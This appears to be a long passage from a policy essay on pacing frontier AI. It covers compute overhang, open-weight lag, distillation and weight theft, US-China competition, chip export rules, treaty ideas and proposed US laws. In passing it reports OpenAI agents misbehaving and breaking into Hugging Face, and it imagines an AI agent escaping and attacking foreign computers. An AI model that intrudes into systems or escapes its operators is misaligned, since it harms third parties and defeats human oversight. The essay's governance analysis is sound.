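The spread of open-weight models reduces this income. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes a fear among investors that open-weight models that are nearly as good and far cheaper will destroy the leading companies' profit margins. Price cuts and discounts already lowered Anthropic's revenue by about $600 million between the second and third quarters, though competition from closed models may account for much of that.

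### Overhang

A limit on research doesn't stop chip production. If the world keeps adding chips during a slowdown, it builds an *overhang*, a stock of unused research potential that companies could draw on when the limit ends. This is true even if the chips are serving customers in the meantime, as most proposals intend.

The stock would grow quickly. The world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. Suppose an agreement holds research compute at its starting level for three years while total capacity keeps growing at that rate. If research then returned to its old share of all chips, it would immediately have 36 times as much compute. Under the square-root rule from the earlier examples, research would go six times faster.

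The agreement would still have gained some time, but progress afterward would be faster than if nobody had slowed down. In this example, companies would catch up within nine months of the agreement's end, making progress that would have taken them about 15 months without an agreement. Each milestone would arrive between 9 and 15 months late, but society would have little more than half as long to adjust to it before the next. If the later levels of capability are the most dangerous, the delay is not worth the faster progress that follows.

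The AI Futures Project calls such a stock of compute "dry tinder" and fears that AI would advance very fast once an international agreement dissolved. It worries less about domestic slowdowns, which would probably be too short to build up much of a stock. Its plan for an international agreement includes "mutually assured compute destruction", under which both sides would lose their chips if the agreement collapsed. That might deter a government from leaving, but losing the chips would cut off users as well as researchers.

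Governments could instead use less drastic remedies, such as raising the limit in steps so that researchers regained access to the chips over several years. They could also require some new data centers to use equipment suited only to inference, so that a company would have to refit those centers before training a large model there. The draft treaty's limit on chip production would reduce the overhang directly, but it would also leave fewer chips to serve users, which is a serious drawback for a policy meant to let AI spread.

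Customers might slow the switch back. By the end of a long agreement, hospitals and banks would be paying for those chips and relying on them, so a company would have to break contracts to reclaim all the chips at once. This restraint is probably weakest when it matters most, because a company about to automate its own research might decide that reclaiming the chips is well worth the lost business.

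### What companies learn from use

Wider use of AI can give companies more data for training their next models. A programmer who accepts one of a model's suggestions, rewrites another and then runs the finished code has in effect graded the model's work, and a company that keeps these records can train on them. The AI Futures Project proposes banning both training on customer data and buying AI-generated data from outside. It thinks employee interviews and whistleblower protections might be enough to enforce these bans if the penalties were harsh, though it would prefer to have auditors inside the company as well.

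Even with full compliance, staff could still learn from reading complaints and noticing which jobs the model does badly, and choose their research accordingly. Regulators would probably have to accept this, because a ban would be hard to enforce and would make products worse.

Use by other developers is harder to deal with. Anyone with access to a strong model can have it write and debug the code for another model. The AI Futures Project would apply its nine-month waiting period to AI research everywhere, so someone would have to distinguish that research from customers' ordinary programming. This is possible for a model on a company's own servers, although customers whose agreements forbid keeping records would be a gap. But a developer with suitable chips can run an open-weight model without anyone else seeing the work.

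Open-weight models therefore limit how long a waiting period can practically be. The best of them is now about three months behind the public frontier. Under a nine-month rule, a developer who illegally used a free download could have a model roughly six months newer than any available to a company that obeyed the law. Amodei's wait of 60 to 90 days is about as long as the present gap, so developers would have little temptation to do this. The comparison is rough because the gap is measured from a model's release, while the waiting period starts when training ends.

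### Distillation and theft

To distill a model, a developer sends it many questions, collects the answers and trains another model to produce similar ones. According to the Institute for Progress, this lets a follower skip much of the reinforcement learning that took the original developer so much compute. The method works less well when the copying model is far smaller than the one it learns from. The institute therefore also regards limits on rivals' chips as a defense against distillation.

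It also calls for letting American companies warn one another about suspicious accounts without risking an antitrust suit, and for a government-backed partnership to set minimum safeguards for the industry. These measures can make distillation slower and more expensive, but they are unlikely to end it, because distillers and honest customers both need the model's answers. A company with millions of customers will have trouble identifying the few who are collecting answers for distillation, and stricter account checks would also keep out some honest customers.

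Someone who steals a model's weights gets the whole model at once. The institute says that well-resourced, state-backed groups can already steal them and that AI companies cannot prevent it. Diffusion probably increases the risk of theft, since a company that serves customers around the world is likely to keep copies in many data centers. A model capable of fully automated AI research would be an especially attractive target, because a thief could use it to develop its successor.

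The institute proposes that the government build a highly secure data center as a prototype. It cites estimates by the research organization RAND of $37 million to $50 million for a small trial facility and $277 million to $345 million for a full-sized one. Even the full-sized facility would cost only about three percent of what Anthropic spent on compute in one quarter. If a few such facilities would protect the strongest models from theft, cost is a weak reason not to build them.

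Distillation and theft reproduce what another developer has already built. A follower that relies on them can't get far ahead of the leader, and slowing the leader leaves it less to copy. A slowdown would affect a follower less if it had good researchers and enough chips to make its own advances. Most followers probably combine copying with their own research, but nobody outside these companies knows in what proportion, so it is hard to predict how much slowing the frontier would slow everyone else.

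### How far behind are open-weight models?

On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured this lag by finding when a publicly sold closed model first matched Kimi's score on an index of general ability from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

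The gap is wider for hacking. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Barry uses an Epoch AI index of cybersecurity ability to compare models and finds the Chinese model GLM-5.3 ahead of the other open-weight models. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) gives two more estimates, one from Epoch AI's general index and one that Mozilla derived from METR's data on the length of tasks that models can complete.

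| What the comparison measures | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|
| General ability, best open-weight model (Raschka) | 93 days |
| General ability, best American open-weight model (Raschka) | 177 days |
| General ability, average gap (Epoch AI) | About 4 months |
| Length of tasks (Mozilla) | 4.4 months |
| Hacking ability (Barry) | 6–7 months |

Part of the difference comes from timing. Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on November 4, and the gap has grown by a day every day since, because no better open-weight model has appeared. A measurement taken just after a strong release therefore shows a smaller gap than an average over a longer period. The lags at release show no steady trend. Meta's Llama 3.1 came out 71 days behind in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 130 days behind in 2025, and Kimi K3 95 days behind this year.

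The choice of test also affects how large the gap between leader and follower appears. Cloutier and colleagues think it is a mistake to compare models from different years on a single set of benchmarks, because each benchmark is designed for the models of its time. Once both score near the top of an old test, they seem equal even if the leader is much better at harder work. Raschka chose an index meant for comparisons over time, which should reduce the problem.

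By Mozilla's reading of the METR data, the length of tasks that models can complete doubles every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If those rates continued, open models would catch up in about eleven months. But to the extent that open models improve faster by copying closed ones, they will probably slow down as the gap narrows and there is less left to copy.

All these figures use public models as the frontier. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private, and the models that Anthropic and OpenAI have kept for internal use make this very likely. If so, the best open-weight model is more than three months behind the true frontier, though nobody outside the companies can measure the gap.

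If a slowdown bound only the leading closed companies, and the developers of open-weight models kept their pace without the leaders' help, those developers would reach today's public frontier within months and publish their models. A year's delay at the leading companies would then delay overall AI progress by much less than a year. To prevent this, governments would have to apply the same limits to open-weight developers, some of them in other countries, or rely on those developers being unable to keep pace without copying the leaders' models.

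### Harm from existing models

Slowing the development of frontier models does not make existing models safer, and the spread of existing models can itself cause harm. Barry's comparison suggests that anyone with enough hardware can already run an open-weight model about as good at hacking as the best closed models were six or seven months earlier. Even if such a model finds no new kind of attack, it could make familiar attacks faster and cheaper.

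A minimum customer share could add to the problem, because companies might cut prices to keep their chips in use, and some of the new customers would be criminals. The extra monitoring for misuse in Larsen and Dean's example might help with customers on the company's servers, but it wouldn't affect people who run open-weight models themselves.

Familiar attacks can often be stopped with known defenses, and organizations that neglect these would be unlikely to use an extra year to discover new ones. For this kind of harm, governments would probably achieve more by getting people to apply existing defenses, perhaps with the help of the same cheap models, than by delaying the next generation of models. This argument might not hold for biological weapons, where a defense may take years to develop and a single successful attack could be a disaster. The Institute for Progress reports that existing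 models do much better than human virologists on questions about troubleshooting laboratory work. It adds that experts dispute whether AI would help a novice make such a weapon, and that the measured effect was not significant as of mid-2025.

### What governments could still undo

Barnett lists 15 developments that could cost governments the ability to restrain AI, and judges how easily they could reverse each one.

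| How easily governments could reverse it | Developments |
|---|---|
| Almost impossible | Better training methods; new designs and gains from longer inference; development of a catastrophically dangerous model; its release; release of models that can survive without human help |
| Difficult | Losing track of existing chips; losing track of chip production; training across scattered sites; failure of limits on research; society's dependence on AI; geopolitical change |
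| Reversible | Subversion of chip monitoring; AI companies' political influence; states' refusal of inspections; weak enforcement |

Publishing a dangerous model's weights belongs in the first row because anyone can then copy them. If a developer shared the weights with only a small group, the authorities might stop them from spreading further, but could hardly prove that nobody had made another copy. Developing the model belongs in the first row too, even if the developer never releases it, because nobody can yet verify that every copy has been deleted.

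Models that can do AI research are the hardest case for a slowdown. Running such a model could be enough to find better AI methods, so a government could no longer rely on limits on training. Inspectors would have to distinguish AI research from the model's other uses. If anyone is going to act, this is the strongest reason to do so before such models spread.

Dependence on AI builds up more slowly. Barnett expects it to make restraint less popular and strengthen AI companies' political influence, but still wants people to keep using existing models.

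The spread of AI conflicts with a slowdown less than it seems to. A hospital that relies on today's model can keep using it if the next one is late. Dependence becomes a serious obstacle when the government has to withdraw a model that people have built their work around. This could happen if an existing model turns out to be more dangerous than anyone thought, perhaps because someone has found a way to modify it. The longer AI spreads without an alternative for these people, the harder the withdrawal would be.

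Barnett would also keep the chips concentrated in large data centers. Governments could limit direct sales to small buyers and encourage them to rent computing time instead, so that inspectors could find the chips later if necessary. Access to AI could then spread without the hardware. Barnett recommends doing this early, since the last chance may pass without a clear sign.

### The case for open models

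The owner of a rented model can raise the price, change the terms or end the service, so advocates of open models want people to have an alternative. Mozilla, one of these advocates, describes a New Zealand broadcaster that builds speech models for Māori, a language with almost no commercial market. It works under a license that leaves the recordings with the communities that gave them. East African farmers diagnose diseased cassava plants with a model small enough to run on a phone without a signal. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model and published its weights, data and code.

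Open models also put pressure on prices. According to Mozilla, one open model in September scored two points below Claude Fable 5 on a general index at 30% of the price. Users who have cut back on AI because of the cost may benefit more from a cheaper model like this than from the next frontier model.

Lambert (2026) begins *Open Language Models*, a lecture at Harvard, with the question of who should control the technology. The Institute for Progress warns that a company far ahead of the public could gain great economic power, or decisive advantages in hacking and persuasion. A free model three months behind limits that advantage, at least for people with the hardware to run it. It also means that if a regulator restrained the leading companies and one of them cheated, everyone else would not be at its mercy.

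Independent researchers benefit from open models because they can examine and modify them without the developer's permission. How much they can learn depends on what the developer publishes. Lambert distinguishes open weights from *open source*, which adds the training data and code so that others can reproduce the work. Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases, and none came with the full account of its data that the usual definition of open source requires. Researchers can study what such a model does, but often can't trace a fault to the data that caused it.

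Not all of these benefits depend on publishing the strongest models immediately. The cassava model and the Māori speech models are far from the frontier, so a rule that delayed publication of only the most capable weights wouldn't affect them. The delay would do more harm to competition and to research on the newest models. But a government can lift a delay if the danger proves exaggerated, while it can't withdraw weights that have already been published. I think that is reason enough to delay publishing models that might substantially automate AI research.

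## Can one country slow down while its rivals continue?

The usual objection to slowing AI in the United States is that China would take the lead and keep it. In *The AI danger that matters most?*, the columnist Thiessen (2026) contrasts AI with the Cold War missile race, in which a country that fell behind could catch up by building faster. He quotes Chris Brose, president of the defense company Anduril, who thinks a country might never recover a lost lead in AI because its rival would use better AI to build the next generation sooner. Advocates of pacing fear the same feedback loop. Anyone who expects automated AI research to be very powerful therefore has more reason to slow down, but also more reason to worry about slowing down alone.

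Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States can't simply stop while China continues. But he asks which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long. He also doubts that a small advantage in AI models would turn into military dominance, since manufacturing, energy and alliances matter too. How much the United States would lose by slowing down therefore depends partly on how large its lead is and how quickly that lead would shrink.

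### How long would the American lead last?

The AI Futures Project estimates that the United States currently leads China by four to eight months, but that China would need about a year to catch up if the United States halted. Dan Wang puts the lead at six to nine months in Freedom Frequency's *America and China* (November 2026).

The year is longer than the lead because Chinese developers now get much of their progress from distilling American models and using methods Americans discovered. After a halt, they would have no new American models or methods to draw on, so they would have to do more of the work themselves. If progress that now takes them four to eight months took twelve, they would be moving at one to two thirds of their present speed.

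Most pacing proposals would slow American research without halting it. If the United States went at half speed while China kept its present speed, an American lead of 4 to 8 months would last 8 to 16 months, or longer if China also slowed because it had less to copy. Larsen and Dean's cap, which is estimated to cause a delay of about a year, could use up most of that time.

The AI Futures Project would want the United States to speed up again if Chinese dominance seemed imminent. American companies could do this fairly quickly by moving chips from serving customers back to research. But the US government would need to know how good China's unreleased models were, and a public ranking wouldn't show that.

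The group also thinks a slowdown could give American companies a longer lead over China in superhuman AI. These companies can't yet keep foreign intelligence services from stealing their models, so if they raced to build superhuman AI, China might have it almost immediately afterward. If they used the extra time to improve their security, they might build it later but keep it to themselves for longer.

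### Nine times the chips

In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Forethought, 2026), Parrack argues that America's real advantage is its compute, not its few months' lead in models. Parrack estimates that the United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, while Wang's figure is seven. *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (RAND, 2025) put the US share of total AI compute at 77% and China's at 12%, a ratio of about six and a half.

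The gap between individual companies is smaller. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times the compute of its Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast at the same level of capability. This fits the square-root rule used in earlier examples (√3.5 ≈ 1.9). If so, the American company could match its Chinese rival's speed with less than a third of its own compute.

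Larsen and Dean's cap comes close to this point. Suppose both companies would normally put 64% of their compute into capabilities research, and only the American one is held to 15%. The American company would then have 82% of its rival's research compute and would work about 9% more slowly than its rival. With the 19% share in Larsen and Dean's example, the two would be practically level. A cap that roughly halved the speed of American research might therefore reduce the lead only slightly, provided the Chinese company couldn't make up the difference by copying.

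Parrack's estimate also roughly agrees with the AI Futures Project's. If Chinese research on its own runs at 1/1.9 of the American speed, that is 53%, near the middle of the range of a third to two thirds. Both estimates are rough judgments, so their agreement is only modest support.

The other part of the argument concerns the use of existing models. If China had one unit of compute and the United States had nine, and America matched China in putting half a unit into research, America would have 8.5 units left for everything else and China 0.5, a ratio of 17 to 1. Parrack treats the remaining compute as AI labor for the economy and, if necessary, the armed forces, with several AI defenders for every attacker. If he is right, a country can slow its frontier development and still become stronger by using the models it has.

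Parrack adds that pacing might cause no net delay, because haste has caused delays too. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have set OpenAI back by weeks to months, and the company has notified more than 100 organizations of misbehavior by its agents. This is the weaker part of the case, because a company with a smaller research budget can still be careless, and one company's bad year doesn't show that a slower industry would have fewer accidents.

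### Where the compute argument could fail

Parrack considers three objections: China might pool its chips while American companies kept theirs separate, export controls might fail during the slowdown, and the United States might lose its lead by accident.

The American advantage would shrink most if China pooled its resources in one project. Suppose three American companies split the nine units equally and each observes a 15% cap, which leaves each with 0.45 units for research. If China put its entire unit into one project, that project would run about one and a half times as fast as any of the three. China probably wouldn't go that far, because it would have nothing left for its own users. But a ninefold national advantage doesn't guarantee that any one American company stays ahead.

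CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* made this point before Parrack's paper did, arguing that national chip totals matter less than whether China can gather enough chips for one laboratory to match American capabilities. It estimated that China already had access to enough chips to match a training cluster of about 100,000, and might later match clusters of 300,000 to 500,000. It projected that on current trends a single frontier model would need millions of chips by 2030, which would be much harder for China to gather.

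The ninefold ratio depends on export controls, so it could fall if smuggling increased or Chinese factories improved. If both countries kept their best models secret, the United States would also struggle to notice in time that it had accidentally lost its lead. These dangers grow the longer the slowdown lasts. The compute advantage makes a one-year slowdown look manageable, mostly because the United States could change course, but it is a poor reason to expect that the country could slow down alone for a decade.

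### Chip controls and the AI diffusion rule

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. These controls are evidence on whether a government can limit AI development without limiting its use. In one respect they do the reverse, because a chip shortage affects wide use first. RAND points out that even American companies spent only a fraction of their compute on training frontier models. A country with few chips can concentrate them on one strong model, but it can't then offer that model cheaply to everybody.

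In January 2025, days before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the *AI diffusion rule*, which would have extended chip licensing to the whole world. It sorted countries into three tiers.

| Tier | Countries | Access to advanced American chips |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The United States and 18 close allies | Almost unrestricted |
| 2 | Most other countries | About 50,000 H100s' worth per country through 2027, with more for approved companies |
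| 3 | China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes | Effectively barred |

Orders of up to about 1,700 H100s did not count toward a country's limit. The rule also generally required a license to send a model's unpublished weights outside the allied countries if the model was trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. Published weights were exempt. A hospital in a second-tier country could still have used an American model over the internet, because the rule restricted where chips and weights could be located, not who could use the models.

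That was a workable way to separate use from possession, but other governments didn't want to rely on it. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, amid protests from industry and American allies and partners, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The announcement came just before the main requirements would have applied, so there is no record of how well they would have worked. The protests suggest that a country may regard a limit on its chips as a limit on its use of AI, even if it can rent the same models from abroad.

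### A chip for inference

Nvidia's H20 chip came closer to separating training from inference in hardware. Nvidia designed it for China to comply with export limits that the United States had tightened in October 2023. It does arithmetic at only about 15% of the H100's speed, but it has more memory (96 gigabytes instead of 80) and reads it about a fifth faster.

A developer would need nearly seven H20s to match one H100's arithmetic, but for some inference the H20 was as good or better. Training involves a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data that a chip fetches. But when a model writes an answer, the chip has to read the model's weights repeatedly, so the speed of its memory often limits how fast it runs.

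The distinction between training and inference chips became less useful as companies used reinforcement learning more. In reinforcement learning, a model makes practice attempts by running inference, so a chip that is good at serving customers is also good at producing training material for the next model. Reasoning models made inference chips even more valuable. In ChinaTalk's *AI Geopolitics in the Age of Test-Time Compute*, the historian Chris Miller asks whether controls on such infrastructure are becoming less about particular military uses and more about a country's productivity.

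In April 2025, the US government began requiring a license to sell the H20 to China, which stopped sales, but in July it said it would grant licenses. Chinese officials then discouraged companies from buying the chip. The US government has since gone further and licensed the H200, which matches the H100 in arithmetic speed and has much more memory. The H200 is not weakened for training, so the government no longer relies on chip design to limit Chinese buyers to inference.

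According to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), the H200 is still the most advanced chip that China may buy with a license. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said there had been few orders because the country was trying to build its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind, though he was defending his government's policy.

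### The rule of November 2026

Until recently, a Chinese company that couldn't buy a chip could often rent one in another country. A rule that took effect on November 19 limits this. As Morrison Foerster explains, an exporter now needs a license if it knows its chips will go to a data center providing "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or certain other countries. The rule also requires licenses for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for qualifying American companies. It formally rescinds most of the AI diffusion rule, including the controls on model weights.

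"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, the combined speed of about 760 H100s. At full rated speed, that many chips would take about five months to perform 10^25 FLOP and more than four years to perform 10^26. The same chips could instead answer questions for many customers.

The limit applies to each data center, or to several if their operators link them to work as one. Chinese companies could therefore still rent moderate numbers of chips at separate sites, which would be adequate for much inference but awkward for training a frontier model. To that extent, the rule restricts development more than use. But because it limits the size of a connected group of chips, a large Chinese AI service would exceed the limit as easily as a training run would.

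### What an agreement would add

The AI Futures Project thinks slowing down at home can gain at most a year or so unless China also regulates. An international agreement might gain years or even decades, because it would restrain the followers as well as the leader. Governments could also aim for a particular level of risk, which is hard when one of the developers is outside their control.

An international agreement is difficult because other governments have to agree to it. The US government can choose auditors for American companies by itself, but China would have to accept the auditors for an agreement, and might demand more access to American data centers than an American regulator would. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* concedes that its proposed treaty would give up the American lead, risk leaks of sensitive information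 through inspections, and impose costs on industry and financial markets.

Unmonitored chips, which the AI Futures Project calls "dark compute", are another problem. They may belong to a country that hasn't joined the agreement, or to a member that has hidden them. A few don't matter much while everyone else is doing research at full speed, but during a long slowdown even a modest secret project might overtake the rest.

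An agreement made in a hurry would hurt users more than one prepared in advance. If governments had not prepared ways to check what chips were doing, the AI Futures Project says, each country might temporarily have to shut down most of its AI chips. With preparation, they could refit data centers to be suitable only for inference and keep services running. Even a government that doubts it will ever need an agreement therefore has a strong reason to develop the necessary equipment early.

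Advocates disagree about whether a larger American lead would help secure an agreement with China. Anthropic wants tighter export controls and expects safety talks with China to be most likely to succeed if America keeps its compute advantage. Bauschard asks how China would react to the prospect of overwhelming American superiority. A weaker China might have more reason to sign but would also have more reason to suspect that the agreement was meant to keep it weak.

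### AI 2040

The AI Futures Project's most detailed plan for an agreement is a scenario published in July 2026. The project's *AI 2040* announcement presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, the American and Chinese governments delay the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. *Introducing Plan A*, by a contributor to the project, calls a joint regulatory regime with China the linchpin. The scenario's American government becomes alarmed by a series of new models but believes it can't slow down alone, because China would carry on.

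During the decade of delay, AI keeps spreading through the economy, and by the mid-2030s only 8% of Americans are in paid work. So even if governments can hold back frontier AI, the spread of less advanced systems could change society drastically.

The plan would make breaking the agreement difficult and unrewarding. Governments would refit data centers for inference, which would delay any return to large training runs. All AI research would be public, so secret work would be easier to notice and no one would have a private stock of better methods. The plan's last resort is mutually assured compute destruction, in which both sides would lose their chips.

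Neither side could then gain by being first to put its chips back into research. But the threat works only on chips that somebody can find. A country that had secretly kept 1% of the world's chips would own nearly all the compute that survived, so the deterrent makes hidden chips more valuable. Rivals might also doubt the threat after a minor violation, since no government would want to shut down its own hospitals' AI over a disputed inspection. Milder penalties, such as a temporary loss of imported chips, would be easier to believe.

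### Would the nuclear bargain work for AI?

Countries without strong AI of their own have little reason to accept limits that only preserve someone else's lead. Governments could offer them access to AI in return for restraint. The usual precedent is the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which took effect in 1970 and which nearly every country has joined. Countries without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and accepted inspections. In exchange, they kept the right to peaceful nuclear technology and received a promise of help with it. The five recognized nuclear powers agreed to negotiate on disarmament.

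Peaceful and military nuclear technology overlap, much as serving AI customers and doing AI research do. The best-known example is India's first nuclear test, in May 1974. Canada had supplied a research reactor and the United States the heavy water for it, both for peaceful purposes. India extracted plutonium from the reactor's spent fuel and used it in the test, which it called a peaceful nuclear explosion.

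India had not signed the treaty, and the reactor was not under international inspection. The case therefore shows that a promise of peaceful use offers little protection without inspections, not that the treaty's own inspections failed. Supplier countries responded by forming the Nuclear Suppliers Group to tighten export controls. A government that sold AI chips abroad "for inference only" would face the same problem as India's suppliers if the owner decided to train models with them.

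The bargain is harder with AI than with nuclear technology. Inspectors can detect missing plutonium by weighing what remains, but a thief who copies a model leaves the original in place. An AI model supplied for ordinary programming may also help to build its successor, which a reactor doesn't do. Finally, a successful training run may leave no sign outside the data center, while a nuclear test can be detected from the other side of the world.

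The supplier of hosted AI can monitor how customers use it and cut them off immediately, which is much harder to do with a reactor. But this control also makes hosted AI a poor offer. In June 2026, an American order cut off foreign users of Claude Fable 5 within hours. A government that remembers this will be reluctant to give up its own research in exchange for a service that Washington can end so quickly. It would rather have chips or weights, which the supplier can't easily take back.

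A sensible offer might combine hosted access to strong models with weights for older or specialized ones. Several countries could run the service together so that no single government could switch it off. This could attract countries without a frontier industry, but it would do less to attract China, which has its own and has shown little interest in the American chips it is allowed to buy. A deal between Washington and Beijing would have to be closer to an arms control agreement between equals.

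### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

China officially supports both wide use of AI and human control over it. Before the November meeting of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen, Chinese state television described making AI more accessible and inclusive as a key priority (CGTN, *AI meets APEC*, 2026). At the meeting, Xi Jinping called for AI to remain under human control, while Donald Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Xi's statement is compatible with slowing frontier AI but does not commit China to doing so. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that China is courting other countries with open-source AI, which gives it a commercial and diplomatic interest in wide access.

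The United States and China have moved from talks to modest agreements within a year. Their discussion of AI in Beijing in May ended with nothing signed (Stan, 2026, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*). On September 25, during Xi's visit to Washington, the White House announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. China's State Council confirmed both the next day. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two statements, which are nearly identical except that the American one calls the technology "super intelligence", the term Trump prefers.

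Lim and Kok (2026), in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*, report that the two countries are exploring a system for AI incidents that threaten national security, but that mistrust remains an obstacle. The system resembles the hotlines that nuclear powers use in a crisis. It could help if an AI agent escaped from a company in one country and attacked computers in the other, because the victim might otherwise think the attack was deliberate. It doesn't require either country to limit its research or let anyone inspect a data center.

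Before the Shenzhen meeting, Bessent said he hoped to build the notification channel with China and exchange standards for testing models (Phoenix, November 2026). Afterward, he instead announced an agreement that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. Ng (2026) reports in *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* that disputes over AI chips and export controls remained unresolved. The new American limits on renting chips took effect on the day Trump and Xi met.

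The Institute for Progress recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for managing rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare ways of verifying an agreement. Neither government would have to slow down to do this, so it is a realistic subject for the next Trump–Xi meeting, due in Miami in mid-December. The work would also show whether the two governments can agree on technical details, such as what an inspector may see, before either has to risk its position in AI by relying on an agreement.

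## Who supports these measures, and could they become law?

An agreement with China would take time, but the United States could regulate its own companies without one. President Donald Trump opposes slowing them. He told reporters in September, "Whoever wins AI, wins" (Hendrix, 2026, *Multiple Polls Find Most Americans Think AI is Moving Too Fast*). People who want slower progress disagree about how much slower it should be and whether Congress, the states or the companies should slow it.

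### The main positions

Some company leaders, including Amodei, want to pace AI development without pausing it. Amodei gives three reasons against stopping: authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, the benefits of AI are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that companies could not. In his "Race to the Top" strategy, a leading company adopts careful practices that rivals then copy, partly because recruits ask for them. He admits that staying in the lead also speeds up the field. Altman's position is similar. He wants limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people, but would raise them as safety measures and human abilities improve, according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He's Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

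Some researchers think this order is wrong and want a halt first. Lifland argues that an immediate pause would gain time and show China that the United States is serious about a deal. If talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without falling behind, while the government tried to slow China down too. The argument is strong if safety takes many years to achieve, because a lead of a few months would not be long enough. Its weakness is that the United States would make its main concession before China had offered anything.

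The Institute for Progress accepts the need to prepare but has not concluded that anyone should slow down yet. Its proposals include at least $84 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which would be useful even if the risks proved small. The institute also thinks setting thresholds in advance could help people with different forecasts compromise. Someone who considers runaway progress impossible gives up little by accepting a rule that applies only if it happens.

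David Sacks, a Trump adviser and the president's former AI czar, opposes any system of government approval. He would rely on product liability, which lets people sue over harm from a defective product, and he tells companies that worry about the pace to slow down without asking for anything in return (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*). "I think this is becoming a panic," Sacks said in an interview for CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*. In December, Axios reported that he had called Amodei's latest plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself.

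Sacks has a point about the danger of giving officials such power. Companies would lobby any agency that could forbid a rival's training run, and the withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 began with a phone call from another company. But liability applies only after the harm is done, and no company could pay for a global catastrophe. Victims may also decide not to sue. A reader commenting on the AI Futures Project's proposals points out that a lawsuit by Hugging Face, which OpenAI's agents broke into, looks unlikely now that it has agreed to let Nvidia buy it. Amodei wants both regulation and liability, and would not let a company escape a lawsuit by showing it had followed the regulations.

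### Is pacing good business?

A company might favor pacing for commercial reasons, since research costs money and serving customers earns it. Albergotti (2026) suggests in *Pacing the frontier is more about business models than AI models* that spending billions on a race for the most capable model may not be the best sales pitch.

Anthropic's accounts show how large the temptation could be. If the company had moved a tenth of its $8.9 billion of compute in the first half of 2026 from research to serving customers, and still charged about five times what that service cost, it would have taken in about $4.5 billion more. The increase would probably have been smaller, because selling so much more would push prices down.

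However, customers pay those prices for models that are better than the alternatives. A company that slowed down alone would soon be selling an older model against rivals' newer ones and against open-weight models that are only months behind. It can profit from a slower race only if its competitors slow down too. A company that sincerely feared the technology would also ask for a joint rule, for the same reason, so the request is weak evidence of motive.

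Amodei would let the government stop Anthropic's training runs, leave the company open to lawsuits, and allow states to pass stricter laws. A company that wanted only protection from competition would be unlikely to ask for these. But he prefers conditions based on safety to a cap on research compute, which suits a company that considers itself better at safety than its rivals. Parekh adds that a compute cap would directly reduce demand for chips, but demand might hold up if companies could keep buying chips and only had to use more of them to serve customers.

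### Amodei's five principles and OpenAI's alternative

Amodei's November essay outlines a federal law with five parts:

1. Companies would assess the risks whenever they began training a new frontier model or using one internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or outsiders they license, would test frontier models, and the government could block unacceptably dangerous ones.
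3. Evaluators with roughly the access of employees would work inside every frontier company.
4. A waiting period would keep significantly stronger models out of AI research for a time.
5. An agency could stop companies from training or deploying models past set levels of capability unless safety and security had kept up.

Parekh notes that the second and fifth parts together come close to a license to train. An agency could stop a training run because a company's safeguards were inadequate, even if the model posed no imminent danger. Parekh thinks this is the essay's most far-reaching idea and the one that received the least attention.

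In June, OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) proposed a federal law with much weaker powers, but agreed that no single company should decide the pace of AI.

| | Amodei, November | OpenAI, June |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | Compulsory for frontier models | Compulsory for the most capable models, once CAISI is ready |
| Power to block a model | Yes, including training and internal use | No, CAISI only recommends changes |
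| Unreleased models | Company assesses risk at the start of training or internal use | Certified outsiders make periodic assessments |
| State laws | States may go further in most areas | Federal law replaces state laws on the same risks |
| Liability | Following the rules gives no protection | No blanket protection |

Under OpenAI's version, a developer could release its model without penalty if CAISI missed the deadline for testing it. A government that wanted to weaken the law could therefore leave CAISI short of staff. OpenAI's wish to replace state laws fits Sacks's suspicion of industry better than anything in Amodei's plan does. Mowshowitz, who often criticizes Anthropic, strongly agrees with Amodei that states should stay free to act.

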